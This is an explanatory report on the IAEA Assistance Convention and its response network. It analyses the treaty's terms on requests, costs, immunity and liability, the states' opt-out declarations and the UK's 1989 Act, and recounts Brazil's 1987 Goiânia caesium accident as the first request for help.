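# Requests for Help under the Nuclear Assistance Convention and the IAEA Response and Assistance Network, 1986 to 2026

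## What the Assistance Convention and its network are for

The Assistance Convention is a treaty (in full, the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency) that lets a state ask other states or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for experts, equipment and medical care after a radiation accident. The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its member states adopted the Convention on 26 September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and it came into force on 26 February 1987. The agency also keeps the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register of national teams that could travel to an emergency or advise from home.

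The Chernobyl reactor accident prompted the Convention. Brazil made the first request under it in 1987, for help with a caesium source from a disused clinic in the city of Goiânia. The Convention covers both reactor accidents and accidents with radioactive sources, which require rather different help.

A reactor accident happens at a known site with an operator, trained staff and an emergency plan. The danger comes from the amount of radioactive material in the core, which keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts, and radioactive gas and dust can escape and drift across borders. A radiological emergency is caused by exposure to radiation or a release of radioactive material, often with no reactor involved. Typically, someone has lost a radioactive source, stolen it or sold it for scrap, and the authorities don't know until a doctor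 becomes suspicious of a burn that will not heal. Fewer people are harmed, but responders must first find the source.

Any country can have an emergency of this sort. Togo has no nuclear power station, but it uses radioactive sources every day in medicine, industry, farming, research and security, according to its energy ministry in Sputnik Afrique's *Le Togo adhère à quatre conventions internationales dans le domaine du nucléaire* (2026). The list of parties to the treaty published by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, marks 31 of the 127 states as having a working nuclear power plant. The other 96, like Togo, would be asking for help with a radioactive source or with fallout from another country's reactor.

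### Sources, contamination and dose

Hospitals use strong radioactive sources to treat tumours, and industry uses them to look for cracks in welds. Most are sealed sources, which means the manufacturer has enclosed the radioactive material in a metal capsule or bonded it into a solid to keep the material in while letting radiation out. The strength of a source is measured in becquerels (atomic decays per second), and a radiotherapy source may reach tens of trillions of becquerels.

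An intact sealed source exposes a person to radiation only until they walk away or a crew puts the source behind lead, and gamma rays do not make the body radioactive. The dose rate from a small source falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a capsule in a trouser pocket, a centimetre from the skin, irradiates that skin about ten thousand times as fast as it would from a metre away.

Contamination is radioactive material where it should not be, such as on skin, floors or tools, or inside a person who has breathed or swallowed it. People carry it home and spread it to others. Once a capsule of radioactive material breaks, a crew that expected to recover one small object must survey houses and perhaps dig up soil, and the hospital must protect its staff from contaminated patients.

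The radiation dose a body absorbs is measured in grays (Gy). One gray is one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. That much energy warms the tissue by less than a thousandth of a degree, so a person can take a fatal dose and feel nothing at the time. The harm comes from ionisation, which breaks chemical bonds in cells, including those in DNA.

The sievert (Sv) corrects for the type of radiation and for the organ that receives it. Specialists multiply the absorbed dose D in an organ by a radiation factor, H = w_R × D, where w_R is 1 for gamma and beta rays and 20 for alpha particles. They weight each organ's dose by the organ's sensitivity and add the results, E = Σ w_T × H_T, to get the effective dose, a measure of long-term risk to the whole person. The organ weights sum to one, so one gray of gamma rays spread evenly over the body gives an effective dose of one sievert. Natural background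 radiation gives most people two or three thousandths of a sievert a year.

Those factors describe cancer risk at fairly low doses, so doctors treating severe injuries work in gray. Very roughly, one gray to the whole body in a short time causes nausea and a fall in blood cells. Four gray kills about half of untreated people, and few people survive more than ten. A hand that has held a source can receive far more than that without the patient dying, but the tissue may die over the following weeks and the surgeon may have to amputate.

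### What a state may lack

Severe radiation injuries are rare, which is the main reason a state may need foreign help with them. An excellent hospital may never have treated one. A patient whose bone marrow has failed needs isolation, transfusions and a haematologist who knows what to expect. Local burns can deepen for months, so a surgeon who removes too little tissue will have to operate again. A country that sees one such patient in a generation has little reason to keep a specialist ward, and even a rich country may prefer to send the patient to doctors who have treated several.

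Treatment also depends on the dose, which specialists must reconstruct afterwards because people who pick up a lost source are not usually wearing a dosimeter. One method uses white blood cells. Radiation breaks their chromosomes, and some rejoin wrongly into "dicentrics", which have two centromeres instead of one. A laboratory counts these under the microscope. The number per cell, Y, follows the curve Y = c + αD + βD², where D is the dose. The laboratory must already have fitted c, α and β by irradiating blood samples at known doses, which is impractical to begin in the week of the accident. But blood samples can be sent abroad, so a foreign laboratory can do the work without sending anyone. Physicists make a second estimate from the strength of the source and the victims' memories of how close it was and for how long, though victims may remember little.

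Finding and recovering a strong radioactive source requires detectors that can search a wide area, shielded containers, long-handled or remote tools, and people who can plan a job in which each worker has perhaps a minute near the source. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984), drafted by international experts, states that a large accident "would stretch the resources of many countries". Its technical annex lists what an affected state might want to borrow, including helicopters and airborne detectors, robots, whole-body counters (machines that measure radioactive material inside a person), and staff ranging from health physicists to photographers.

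That remark concerns large accidents, where even a state with its own nuclear industry runs short of people and equipment. When a single source is lost, the shortage is narrower, and a few of the right specialists may be enough. The IAEA sorts the help in RANET into eight fields, including source search and recovery, dose assessment and medical support. Only one, assessment and advice for nuclear installations, applies only to reactors and other plants.

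### What counts as a request

Article 2 of the treaty, summarised in ECOLEX's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, lets a state ask for help from another party, directly or through the IAEA, or from the IAEA itself. The state that asks, called the requesting State, may also ask for its injured to be treated abroad. A party that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and tell the requesting State. It may decline, but if it agrees to help, it is called an assisting State.

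When the agency receives an official request, its Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC), which is on call day and night, assesses the request and gives initial advice. According to the IAEA, the IEC may then send a small fact-finding mission to examine the situation on site and recommend whether larger teams should follow.

In the following chapters, an invocation is a request for help that a state makes under the Assistance Convention, or that the IAEA treats as made under it. The definition includes the second kind because a state may ask for help before the treaty binds it. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*, Brazil signed on the day of adoption but did not ratify until December 1990. This was three years after the Goiânia accident.

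Plenty of real help falls outside the definition. Purely bilateral aid does not count, whether a government gives it under a separate agreement or as a favour to a neighbour. A request made directly from one party to another can still be an invocation, however, if the requesting State makes it under the Convention. An unrequested offer of help is not an invocation. Neither is notifying other states of an accident, which is covered by a companion 1986 treaty on early notification, because a government can do that without wanting help.

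Review missions are perhaps the easiest to confuse with emergency help, because the IAEA sends both and the visitors may be the same sort of people. The agency runs peer reviews of how plants operate and how national regulators work, and it also sends experts after an accident to draw lessons. In these cases a government has invited outsiders to judge its arrangements, not to deal with an emergency it cannot handle alone. Counting such visits would overstate how often the treaty has been used.

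### The terms on offer before 1986

Before the Convention, states helped one another after radiation accidents. Some had agreements with their neighbours, and the rest arranged what help they could when an accident happened. In February 1982 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of member states that oversees the agency's work, asked the Director General to convene experts on how to make such help easier. A first group recommended a single set of model terms. A second group, with experts and observers from 22 states and three international organisations, wrote the terms in five days in April 1983. The agency published them in January 1984 as information circular INFCIRC/310. In 1985 it published a companion set on exchanging information about radioactive releases that cross borders, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*.

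The experts intended the model terms as a basis for bilateral or regional agreements made in advance, or for two governments to adopt on the spot after an accident. The terms already cover much of what such an agreement must settle. The requesting State has overall control on its own territory, while the head of the visiting team keeps operational control of that team. The requesting State repays the costs unless the two States agree otherwise. It also takes over the helpers' defence if third parties sue them, and lets the helpers' equipment in and out duty-free.

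Nearly all of this is worded with "should" where a treaty would use "shall". The IAEA guidelines also contain a disclaimer that using the terms does not require any state to request, accept, offer or provide help. The guidelines amounted to a draft contract, which could save days of negotiation if both governments liked it. It was of little use if one of them did not, or if neither of the officials arranging help by telephone knew of it.

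The drafters divided a nuclear accident into an early phase of hours to a day or two, an intermediate phase of days to weeks, and a late phase of months to years. They expected foreign help to be limited in the early phase, so states and their plant operators would have to manage the first hours themselves. To shorten the delay after that, the annex recommends that a state ask for help as soon as the need is clear and describe in its request the accident, what it can already do, and what it lacks. If the helpers cannot tell from a distance what to bring, the annex suggests that the requesting state admit a small advance party to find out, much as fact-finding missions do today.

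Before the Chernobyl accident, the IAEA had drafted guidelines with model terms for mutual assistance, and the Convention's preamble notes this earlier work (IAEA, 2019). The accident led states to negotiate a treaty with binding terms, though they could opt out of some of the most important ones.

### The parties today, and the question

The IAEA's status list, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, showed 128 parties as updated on 14 November 2023. Liberia joined in September 2024, and the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) gives 129. The Dutch Treaty Database also lists Uzbekistan, from July 2025, and Kyrgyzstan, from September 2025, which brings the total to 131, the same figure the NEA gives. Four of the parties are organisations: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the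 World Meteorological Organization.

Togo may be the next state to join the convention. Sputnik Afrique reported that both chambers of its parliament had approved accession by early July 2026, but Togo will join only when it deposits its instrument of accession with the IAEA, and the treaty will bind it thirty days later. About a third of the 193 members of the United Nations have not joined. Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo signed in 1986 but have never ratified.

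A standing treaty is attractive because nobody wants to negotiate liability while a patient needs urgent treatment. But improvising is more workable than it sounds, because friendly governments can act on a telephone call and have had model terms for a written agreement since 1984. The treaty does not compel a party to help, and registering a team in RANET does not oblige a State to send it. If the arrangements are worth having, it must be because a requesting State knows whom to call, gets an answer quickly and does not have to negotiate money and legal protection from scratch.

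Over four decades of requests, have a standing treaty and a register of teams brought help sooner, and on clearer terms, than governments would have managed by improvising? The evidence is bound to be imperfect, because each emergency happens once and cannot be rerun without the treaty. The arrangements could shorten the time from recognising an emergency to requesting help, and from the request to the arrival of help. No convention can shorten the wait before recognition, and with a lost source, weeks may pass before anyone realises that radiation caused the injury.

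## The 1986 terms on requests, costs, immunities and liability

The Convention has nineteen articles, of which Articles 2 to 11 govern a mission from the request to the team's return home. They specify who directs the work on the ground but leave open who pays for it. They also set detailed rules on immunity and liability, but any state may opt out of those rules.

### Making a request and answering it

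A party may ask for help no matter where the accident began, so a country downwind of a damaged reactor has the same right to ask as the country that owns the reactor. A party may also ask international organisations other than the IAEA, where appropriate.

The drafters did not define the events that give rise to this right. In a 1989 commentary reprinted in NEA (2019), the lawyer Berthold Moser took the meaning of "nuclear accident" from the companion treaty on early notification, but he found "radiological emergency" extremely hard to define. He read it as including situations in which nobody has yet been harmed, so a state can ask for help to prevent an injury. He was unsure whether it includes damage from nuclear weapons, since the IAEA deals with peaceful uses, and he recommended an amendment to clarify this. *Overview of treaties*, a summary from the IAEA's legal office, includes terrorism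 and other malicious acts among the emergencies that the Convention covers.

Article 4 requires each party to name its competent authorities and a point of contact, who may make and receive requests for assistance and accept offers. The point of contact must be available at all hours. El Salvador, for example, named its health ministry when it joined in 2005. A duty officer in another country can use these names to check that a caller speaks for a government.

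The requesting State must specify the scope and type of help it needs and, where practicable, give the assisting party enough information to judge whether it can meet the request. Often the requesting State doesn't know this much on the first day. For example, a health ministry may have four patients with burns and no idea where the radioactive source is. Article 2 then requires the two governments to decide together what to send.

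A State that receives a request only has to decide promptly and reply, and the treaty does not set a deadline in hours. This is a weak duty, since a government can meet it in full by refusing within the hour. Even so, a quick refusal helps the requesting State by letting it try someone else. A week of silence would probably break the treaty, but the requesting State could do little about it in time to matter.

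When it receives a request, the IAEA must make available the resources it has set aside for such cases, pass the request promptly to states and organisations that may have what is needed, and coordinate the help if the requesting State wishes. It must do this for its own member states as well as for parties to the convention, so Brazil could ask for its help in 1987 without having ratified the convention.

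One paragraph of Article 2 applies before any accident. It requires parties to tell the IAEA, "within the limits of their capabilities", which experts, equipment and materials they could make available to others, and on what terms, "especially financial". If every party did this in full, an official looking for help could look up what was available and what it would cost. Because the duty is limited by each party's capabilities, it is hard to show that any state has failed to comply.

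### Control of the work and of the news

Article 3, much like the 1984 model terms, divides control between the requesting State and a supervisor whom the assisting party appoints in consultation with that State. In a search for a lost source, for example, the local authorities decide which district to search and when to evacuate a street, while the visiting team leader decides how long each member may stand near the source. The article uses "shall" for the requesting State's responsibility but only "should" for the appointment of a supervisor. The whole article applies "unless otherwise agreed".

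When patients go abroad for treatment, the state that receives them coordinates the help on its own territory.

The requesting State must also provide local facilities and services as far as it can, and protect visiting personnel and the equipment and materials they bring. Equipment remains the property of whoever supplied it.

Article 6 offers some reassurance to a government that might hesitate to ask for help because it fears publicity abroad about its mistakes. Both sides must protect confidential information that they obtain through the assistance, and may use it only for that assistance. A visiting doctor who wanted to publish a case report using confidential records would presumably need permission. The assisting party must also "make every effort" to coordinate with the requesting State before it releases information about the help to the public. This gives the requesting State no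 veto. Moser took it to mean that the assisting party must obtain that State's agreement where possible, but the wording is looser than that.

### Who pays

In a hypothetical ten-day mission, a team of four specialists costs its government €90,000 in salaries, flights and air freight. The requesting State might owe all of this or nothing, and the treaty sets no default for who pays.

Under the first paragraph of Article 7, the assisting party may offer help free of charge. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider the nature of the emergency, where it originated, the needs of developing countries, the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, and any other relevant factor. When help is provided "wholly or partly on a reimbursement basis", the second paragraph requires the requesting State to repay the costs of the services and all related expenses, except those it has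 already paid directly, such as the team's hotel bill. It must pay promptly unless the two sides agree otherwise, and the assisting party must be free to transfer the money out of the country, except the part that covers local costs. Under the third paragraph, the assisting party may waive or postpone repayment at any time.

None of this determines whether a given mission is free, though Moser and the IAEA have read opposite defaults into it. Moser wrote that the basic principle is free help unless the two states agree otherwise. According to the IAEA's overview, the requesting State reimburses the costs unless the parties agree otherwise. Neither reading fits the text very well. Paragraph 1 only permits free help, and the words "unless otherwise agreed" in paragraph 2 govern how soon the requesting State must pay once it has agreed to do so.

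The 1984 model terms made repayment the default, but the 1986 convention did not keep that rule. Perhaps poorer states would not accept a presumption that they must pay, and states able to send teams would not promise to do so for free.

Two governments have tried to fill the gap with declarations. The United States declared that reimbursement is among its terms for assistance unless it explicitly specifies otherwise or waives payment. A state that asks the United States for help therefore knows to expect a charge and can request a waiver at once. Egypt declared that it reads Article 7 as requiring special regard for the needs of developing countries.

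With most other helpers, the two sides must agree on who pays during the emergency, unless the helper has already notified its financial terms to the IAEA. They can hardly work this out beforehand, because the factors in paragraph 1 include the nature and origin of the accident. A careful official will not accept a foreign team without knowing whether the ministry can afford it, and may need the finance ministry's signature to commit the money. The assisting government needs to know which budget will cover the flights. If the team goes without any discussion of payment, each side can later cite a plausible reading of Article 7 in its own favour. The assisting government can waive the bill afterwards, but that does not help an official who must decide immediately whether to ask for help.

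### Immunity for visiting teams

Specialists who handle a dangerous source in another country run legal as well as physical risks, since they may close a factory, break down a door or injure someone. Article 8 requires the requesting State to give them the "necessary privileges, immunities and facilities" for their work, and then specifies some of these.

Under paragraph 2, team members are immune from arrest, detention and criminal, civil or administrative legal process in the requesting State for acts or omissions "in the performance of their duties". The immunity does not cover acts outside those duties, such as a fight in a bar. Team members also pay no tax there on their work, although they still pay taxes included in the price of goods and services, such as value-added tax. The assisting party must notify the requesting State of each member's name, and the requesting State must accept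 them. A specialist who joins the team at the airport therefore has no protection under paragraph 2 until the requesting State has been notified and accepts them.

Paragraph 3 exempts the team's equipment from tax and customs duty and protects it from seizure. The requesting State must ensure that the equipment is returned and, if asked, arrange for its decontamination as far as it can. It must also facilitate the entry, stay and departure of the team and its equipment. Under Article 9, States along the route need only "seek to facilitate" transit. Saudi Arabia has declared that it is not obliged to do this for States with which it has no diplomatic relations.

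A state need not give any of these privileges to its own nationals or permanent residents. If a surgeon emigrated, kept her citizenship and returned with a foreign medical team, she might be the only member whom a local patient could sue. She might also be the most useful member, because she speaks the language.

Even team members who have immunity must respect local law and keep out of domestic affairs. Article 8 blocks proceedings only in the requesting State, so an injured person can still try to sue in the helper's own country. Article 8 does not provide compensation, which Article 10 covers.

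### Claims, injuries and lost equipment

Article 10(2) moves most of the risk of an accident during the mission to the requesting State. The paragraph applies, unless the parties agree otherwise, to death, injury, loss of property and environmental damage that someone causes on the requesting State's territory, or in another area under its control, while providing the help. The requesting State then has four obligations:

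- It may not sue the assisting party or anyone acting for it.
- It must deal with claims that third parties bring against them.
- It must hold them harmless, meaning that it bears the cost of those claims.
- It must compensate the assisting party for death or injury among the helpers, and for loss of or damage to equipment that is not consumable.

The exception is wilful misconduct by the individual who caused the harm. Even extreme carelessness does not count. A government that wants experienced people to volunteer for unfamiliar and hurried work has good reason to accept this rule, but it means the victim state also pays for its helpers' blunders.

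If the requesting State sends patients abroad and a hospital there harms one of them, Article 10(2) does not apply because the injury occurs outside that State's territory. The hospital's government would have to rely on its own law or a separate agreement.

Paragraph 4 also contains an awkward sentence, which frees the requesting State from having to apply paragraph 2 "to its nationals or permanent residents". This phrase may refer to helpers who are its nationals, as the similar sentence in Article 8 does. It could also refer to claimants, in which case a state could refuse to take over a claim from one of its own citizens. The second reading would remove most of the protection, because most people whom a visiting team might injure are citizens or residents of the country it is visiting. The first reading is therefore more plausible, but a cautious helper would want it confirmed in writing.

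Article 10 does not displace compensation from other sources, such as the separate treaties on liability for nuclear damage or a country's own law.

Under Article 11, either side may ask in writing to end the assistance at any time, after consultation. The two sides must then consult again about how to wind it up properly. This second consultation is a sensible precaution because the request could come while a team is still moving a radioactive source out of its shield.

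### What states opted out of

When it joins, a state may declare under Article 8(9) that it rejects all or part of Article 8(2) and 8(3). Article 10(5) lets it reject Article 10(2) in the same way, or refuse to apply that paragraph in cases of gross negligence. The following counts cover the 127 states that are parties and are based on the text of the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database.

| Declaration | States | Examples |
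|---|---|---|
| Rejects Article 8(2) and (3) entirely | 20 | Australia, Canada, France, India, Republic of Korea |
| Accepts Article 8(2) and (3) in part or on conditions | 11 | Japan, New Zealand, Norway, United Kingdom, United States |
| Rejects Article 10(2) entirely | 24 | Algeria, Cambodia, France, Spain, Türkiye |
| Will not apply Article 10(2) to gross negligence | 8 | Austria, China, Finland, Pakistan |
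| Rejects Article 10(2) only towards states that have themselves limited it | 1 | United States |

Eighteen states reject both sets of rules outright. One is Algeria, which confirmed on ratification the position it had taken on signature, according to the IAEA's list of declarations. Altogether, 40 states have changed their obligations under one or both articles, counting Egypt and Sri Lanka, which apply Article 8 subject to their own law. The other 87 accepted both articles as they stand, including Russia and Ukraine, which opted out only of the compulsory settlement of disputes.

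Some of the partial declarations are very specific. Japan's covers only certain taxes. New Zealand withholds immunity from legal process and from seizure of equipment but keeps the tax exemptions. Eritrea will not grant immunity for traffic violations or for damage caused by a visiting official's car. Sweden reserves the right to recover compensation from a helper who caused the damage intentionally or by gross negligence, so it may pay first and seek repayment from the individual afterwards. Bolivia and Oman reject Article 10(2) as a whole and then add that they will not apply it to gross negligence, which seems unnecessary.

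Article 8(9) expressly permits declarations about paragraphs 2 and 3 only, so the general duty in paragraph 1 remains. France, for instance, must still give a visiting team the immunities "necessary" for its work, which paragraph 1 does not list. A few states went further than the treaty expressly allows. Syria also entered a reservation to paragraph 1, and Italy declared that paragraph 1 covers only the privileges listed in the later paragraphs, "to the exclusion of all else". The treaty contains no general ban on other reservations, so the validity of these is open to argument.

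Both articles impose their duties on the state that receives help, so a declaration by France reduces what France owes to foreigners who help it. Whether it also reduces the protection of French specialists abroad is less clear. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation generally changes the obligations of both sides, so a country that France was helping could withhold from the French team whatever France would withhold from foreigners helping it. The United Nations Treaty Series records the British declaration under Article 8(9) as a "reservation". But the drafters wrote reciprocity into the article on disputes and left it out of Articles 8 and 10, which suggests that they did not mean it to apply there.

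The United States expressly declared that it will owe each state only what that state has agreed to owe in return. France has the least to gain from this arrangement. If a French team helping in the United States injured someone, the American government would have no duty under Article 10(2) to take over the claim.

The opt-outs weaken the treaty, and some of the states that use them, such as France, Canada and India, have large nuclear industries. But the helper's lawyers can look up the declarations in a few minutes, so they will know which terms apply before the team leaves. A complete set of terms applies in 87 states, but almost none apply in Algeria or Thailand, much as before 1986. The newest parties show no trend. Cambodia and Myanmar opted out when they joined in 2022, while the Dutch Treaty Database shows no declarations from Uzbekistan or Kyrgyzstan, which joined in 2025.

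### The British statute

In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. Without a statute, a British court could have heard a case against a visiting specialist regardless of what the government had agreed to in Vienna. Parliament passed the *Atomic Energy Act 1989* in May 1989, and the government ratified the Convention in February 1990.

Section 5 of the Act gives parts of Article 8 the force of law, but only as far as the British declaration allows. The Act's schedule sets out these parts, which include the exemption of equipment from tax and its immunity from seizure. The section gives no privileges or immunities to British nationals or permanent residents. If a court has to decide whether someone has immunity, a certificate from the Secretary of State is conclusive on any relevant fact, such as whether the visitor was on the list that the government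 accepted.

Under the British declaration, helpers from another state receive immunity only to the extent that their own state has accepted the same obligations towards the United Kingdom. A German team would get full immunity from legal process because Germany made no declaration on Article 8, while a French team would get none of the immunities in paragraphs 2 and 3 of that article. Helpers are exempt from income tax on their salaries only if their government pays them and provides the help free.

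Under their conditions, Britain and the United States will each give the other's specialists what the other gives in return. Read strictly, this is circular, because each commitment depends on the other. Both governments would presumably treat it as mutual acceptance, apart from the British limits on tax.

Under the Act, the Secretary of State may also spend public funds on assistance under the Convention, and must pay any reimbursement into the Consolidated Fund, the Treasury's general account. The Act does not give Article 10 the force of law. The United Kingdom made no declaration under Article 10(5), so it has accepted the duty to take over claims against those who assist it, but it owes that duty to other states. A foreign team could not rely on section 5 to enforce it in a British court.

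If the government requests help under Article 2, a British provision with no counterpart in the treaty requires the Secretary of State to make public the request, the help sought and the reasons for it. Other states may keep a request confidential, so Article 6's careful terms on public statements are of less use to Britain, which must announce its own requests.

### A lost detector and an injured cyclist

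An invented accident shows how the declarations affect the bill. The four specialists from the earlier example are searching a town for a lost source from a van with a detector on its roof. The driver has not tightened the bracket properly, and on a bridge the detector comes loose, hits a cyclist and falls into the river. The cyclist, a local citizen, has €60,000 in medical costs and lost wages, and the detector cost €40,000.

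This example assumes that the requesting State had accepted all four members of the team, that none of them is its national, and that the two governments have no other agreement about liability. It also assumes that Article 10(4) does not exclude claims by local citizens and that local law would award the cyclist the full €60,000.

| Declaration by the requesting State | The driver's fault | Who bears the €40,000 detector | Who bears the €60,000 injury |
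|---|---|---|---|
| None | Careless or grossly negligent | Requesting State | Requesting State |
| Article 10(2) excluded | Any | Assisting State | Assisting State or driver if she can sue them; otherwise the cyclist, unless the requesting State chooses to pay |
| Gross negligence excluded | Careless | Requesting State | Requesting State |
| Gross negligence excluded | Grossly negligent | Assisting State | Assisting State or driver if she can sue them; otherwise the cyclist, unless the requesting State chooses to pay |

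With no declaration in force, the requesting State pays €100,000. The cyclist cannot sue the driver in the local courts, because Article 8 gives him immunity for acts performed in the course of his duties. Her own government must deal with her claim instead. It must also pay for the detector, because it is non-consumable equipment. If the driver had deliberately thrown the detector at her, the exception for wilful misconduct would apply and his side would lose this protection.

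If the requesting State has excluded Article 10(2), the assisting State has no claim under that article for its lost detector. If the mission is reimbursable, it might try to claim the €40,000 as an expense under Article 7. The requesting State would reply that lost equipment falls under Article 10(2), which it has excluded.

The cyclist's position then depends on Article 8. In Spain or Peru, which also rejected that article's immunities, she could sue the driver, and the police could detain him. In Cambodia, Colombia and El Salvador, which rejected Article 10(2) but kept Article 8, the driver is immune and no one has promised to take over the claim. She could try suing the assisting State itself, since many countries' courts will hear a case against a foreign state over an injury on their own soil. If that failed, she would depend on her own government's goodwill.

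Under a declaration on gross negligence, who pays depends on how serious the failure to tighten the bracket was. Forgetting to tighten it is probably ordinary carelessness, and the requesting State pays everything. Many lawyers would call it gross negligence if a colleague had warned the driver twice that the detector was loose and he drove on because the team was late, but the treaty does not define the term. If the two governments disagreed, they would first have to consult each other. After a year, either could take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them had also opted out of these procedures, as about three dozen States have.

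If the driver was grossly negligent, Austria's declaration would leave the cyclist in much the same position as Colombia's would. Austria would no longer have to take over her claim, but the driver would keep his immunity in Austrian courts because Austria made no declaration on Article 8. Denmark excluded gross negligence from both articles, so she could sue him in Danish courts.

The two governments can avoid the argument by agreeing before the team leaves who will bear such losses, and the mission's Assistance Action Plan is a natural place to record this. They would still be negotiating during the emergency, but they could consult the declarations and discuss only the gaps. For most requesting States, there are few gaps apart from the cost.

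## Goiânia, 1987: the first request

Unlike the requesting State in the example of the lost detector, Brazil, the first State to ask for help, was not bound by the treaty until more than three years after the accident. Its request therefore tested whether the IAEA could find help and pass it on, but not the rules on cost, immunity and liability, which Brazil had not yet accepted.

### A source left in an empty clinic

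Around the end of 1985, a private radiotherapy institute moved to new premises in Goiânia, a city of about a million people in central Brazil. As the IAEA recounts in *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), the institute took one treatment machine and left another, which contained a caesium-137 source. It did not tell the National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN), which had licensed it. Most of the clinic was later demolished, but the treatment rooms remained, open to anyone.

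The source was 93 grams of caesium chloride with an activity of 50.9 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels). An unshielded person standing a metre away would have received four gray, an often fatal dose, in under an hour. Caesium chloride is a salt that crumbles and dissolves in water, so once its capsule is open, it spreads much more easily than solid metal.

By 13 September 1987, two men looking for scrap had removed the part of the machine that held the source and taken it away in a wheelbarrow. Both were vomiting that day. One of them soon had a swollen hand, and on 15 September a doctor diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food. The other punctured the capsule with a screwdriver, and on 18 September the pieces went to a junkyard.

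The junkyard's manager saw the powder glowing blue in the dark and took the capsule into his house, where friends and relatives came to look at it. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and several people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's six-year-old niece handled it while she was eating. She died, as did the manager's wife and two employees who had worked on the pieces to extract the lead. The manager survived a dose of about 7 gray, higher than his wife's 5.7, possibly because he spent more time out of the house and so received it in stages.

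Brazilian teams monitored about 112,000 people and found 249 of them contaminated, 129 internally. Twenty people needed hospital treatment, and four of them died within four weeks of admission. Clean-up crews demolished seven houses and filled a storage site with 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

### Recognition on 28 and 29 September

The manager's wife was the first to connect the illnesses with the powder. On 28 September she and an employee took what was left of the source by bus to the city's public health department, where she told a doctor that it was "killing her family". The same day, a doctor at the Tropical Diseases Hospital began to suspect that radiation had caused his patients' skin lesions. A colleague had heard separately about the package. The doctors contacted the state's environment department. An official there knew a medical physicist who was visiting the city, but could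 not reach him until the next morning.

On 29 September the physicist borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium prospecting office. While he was still some distance from the health department, the meter read full scale in every direction, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the department at 10:20, just in time to dissuade the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

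By early afternoon he had found widespread contamination at the junkyard and persuaded the family and many neighbours to leave. State health officials were sceptical at first. Nobody reached CNEN's coordinator for nuclear emergencies by telephone until 15:00.

Several doctors saw patients during the fifteen days between the first vomiting and the first suspicion of radiation on 28 September. Until then, no one knew there had been a radiation accident, so no one could have asked another country for help with it.

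### Four days of Brazilian work

The coordinator left Rio de Janeiro at 18:00 on 29 September and reached Goiânia soon after midnight, with two technicians from São Paulo who had joined him on the way. At 03:00 he told CNEN headquarters that the situation was critical and that he would need a lot of help. A CNEN physician landed at 06:30. That morning a crane lowered a length of sewer pipe over the bag of remnants, which someone had left on a chair in the health department's courtyard, and a crew filled the pipe with concrete. The bag held less than a tenth of the caesium, and the rest was in houses, junkyards, soil and people.

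At first, five people did all the radiation protection work. By 1 October there were 20, and a military aircraft took the six most seriously ill patients to a naval hospital in Rio de Janeiro, which kept a ward for casualties from the nuclear power station at Angra. By 3 October CNEN had identified the main contaminated sites, and the authorities had moved residents out of the worst areas. The IAEA treats this as the end of the initial phase.

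Medical care in Goiânia was the weakest point. The general hospital had no staff trained to treat contaminated patients, who went unattended until specialists arrived from Rio de Janeiro. A strike made matters worse, and most of the city's doctors were reluctant to help.

An international panel met in Rio de Janeiro in July 1988 to review the accident. Its report concludes that CNEN's institutes were capable of doing what was necessary, including assessing doses, treating patients and dealing with the contamination. This favourable conclusion calls for some caution because experts chosen by the Brazilian government supplied most of the information. But Brazilian staff did bring the main sites under control within four days of the call to CNEN, which supports the conclusion.

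Brazil had also received foreign help before the accident. Under an IAEA programme on emergency preparedness, it had built laboratories and sent staff abroad on fellowships. One physician who treated the victims had completed a three-month IAEA fellowship on radiation accidents only a few months earlier. He was in Goiânia within about a day of the call to CNEN, sooner than any foreign team could easily have arrived.

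### The message to Vienna

Brazil told the IAEA about the accident "soon after its discovery", in the agency's words, and asked for help under the Convention. The IAEA gives no date or time for this message in its description of the aid, although it timed some events in Goiânia to the half-hour.

*Radiation sources*, an article in the IAEA Bulletin in late 1988, lists who helped. The agency arranged for American medical experts, its own technical cooperation experts and dosimeters, and monitoring equipment from six countries. Six governments also provided experts and equipment directly to Brazil. The table adds each country's treaty status, taken from the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1997), a circular that covers both 1986 treaties.

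| Country | Arranged by the IAEA | Given directly | Treaty status in early October 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | – | Yes | Had not signed; joined in 1990 |
| France | Monitoring equipment | Yes | Signed; approved in 1989 |
| West Germany | Monitoring equipment | Yes | Applied it provisionally; ratified in 1989 |
| Hungary | Monitoring equipment | – | Party |
| Israel | Monitoring equipment | – | Signed; ratified in 1989 |
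| Netherlands | Monitoring equipment | – | Applied it provisionally, except Article 10(2); accepted in 1991 |
| Soviet Union | – | Yes | Party |
| United Kingdom | Monitoring equipment | Yes | Applied it provisionally, as far as its laws allowed; ratified in 1990 |
| United States | Medical experts | Yes | Signed; ratified in 1988 |

France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States used both routes. According to the Spanish edition of the IAEA's accident report, the American help involved REAC/TS, a centre at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that specialises in radiation injuries. The IAEA believed that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had made the source in about 1970.

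The IAEA lists the six governments' direct aid separately, so by its account that aid was not part of the invocation. The Bulletin's list gives no arrival dates for either kind of help and does not record who paid. The United States declared its position on repayment when it signed the treaty in 1986, so Brazil could have known that position a year in advance, although the declaration did not bind it.

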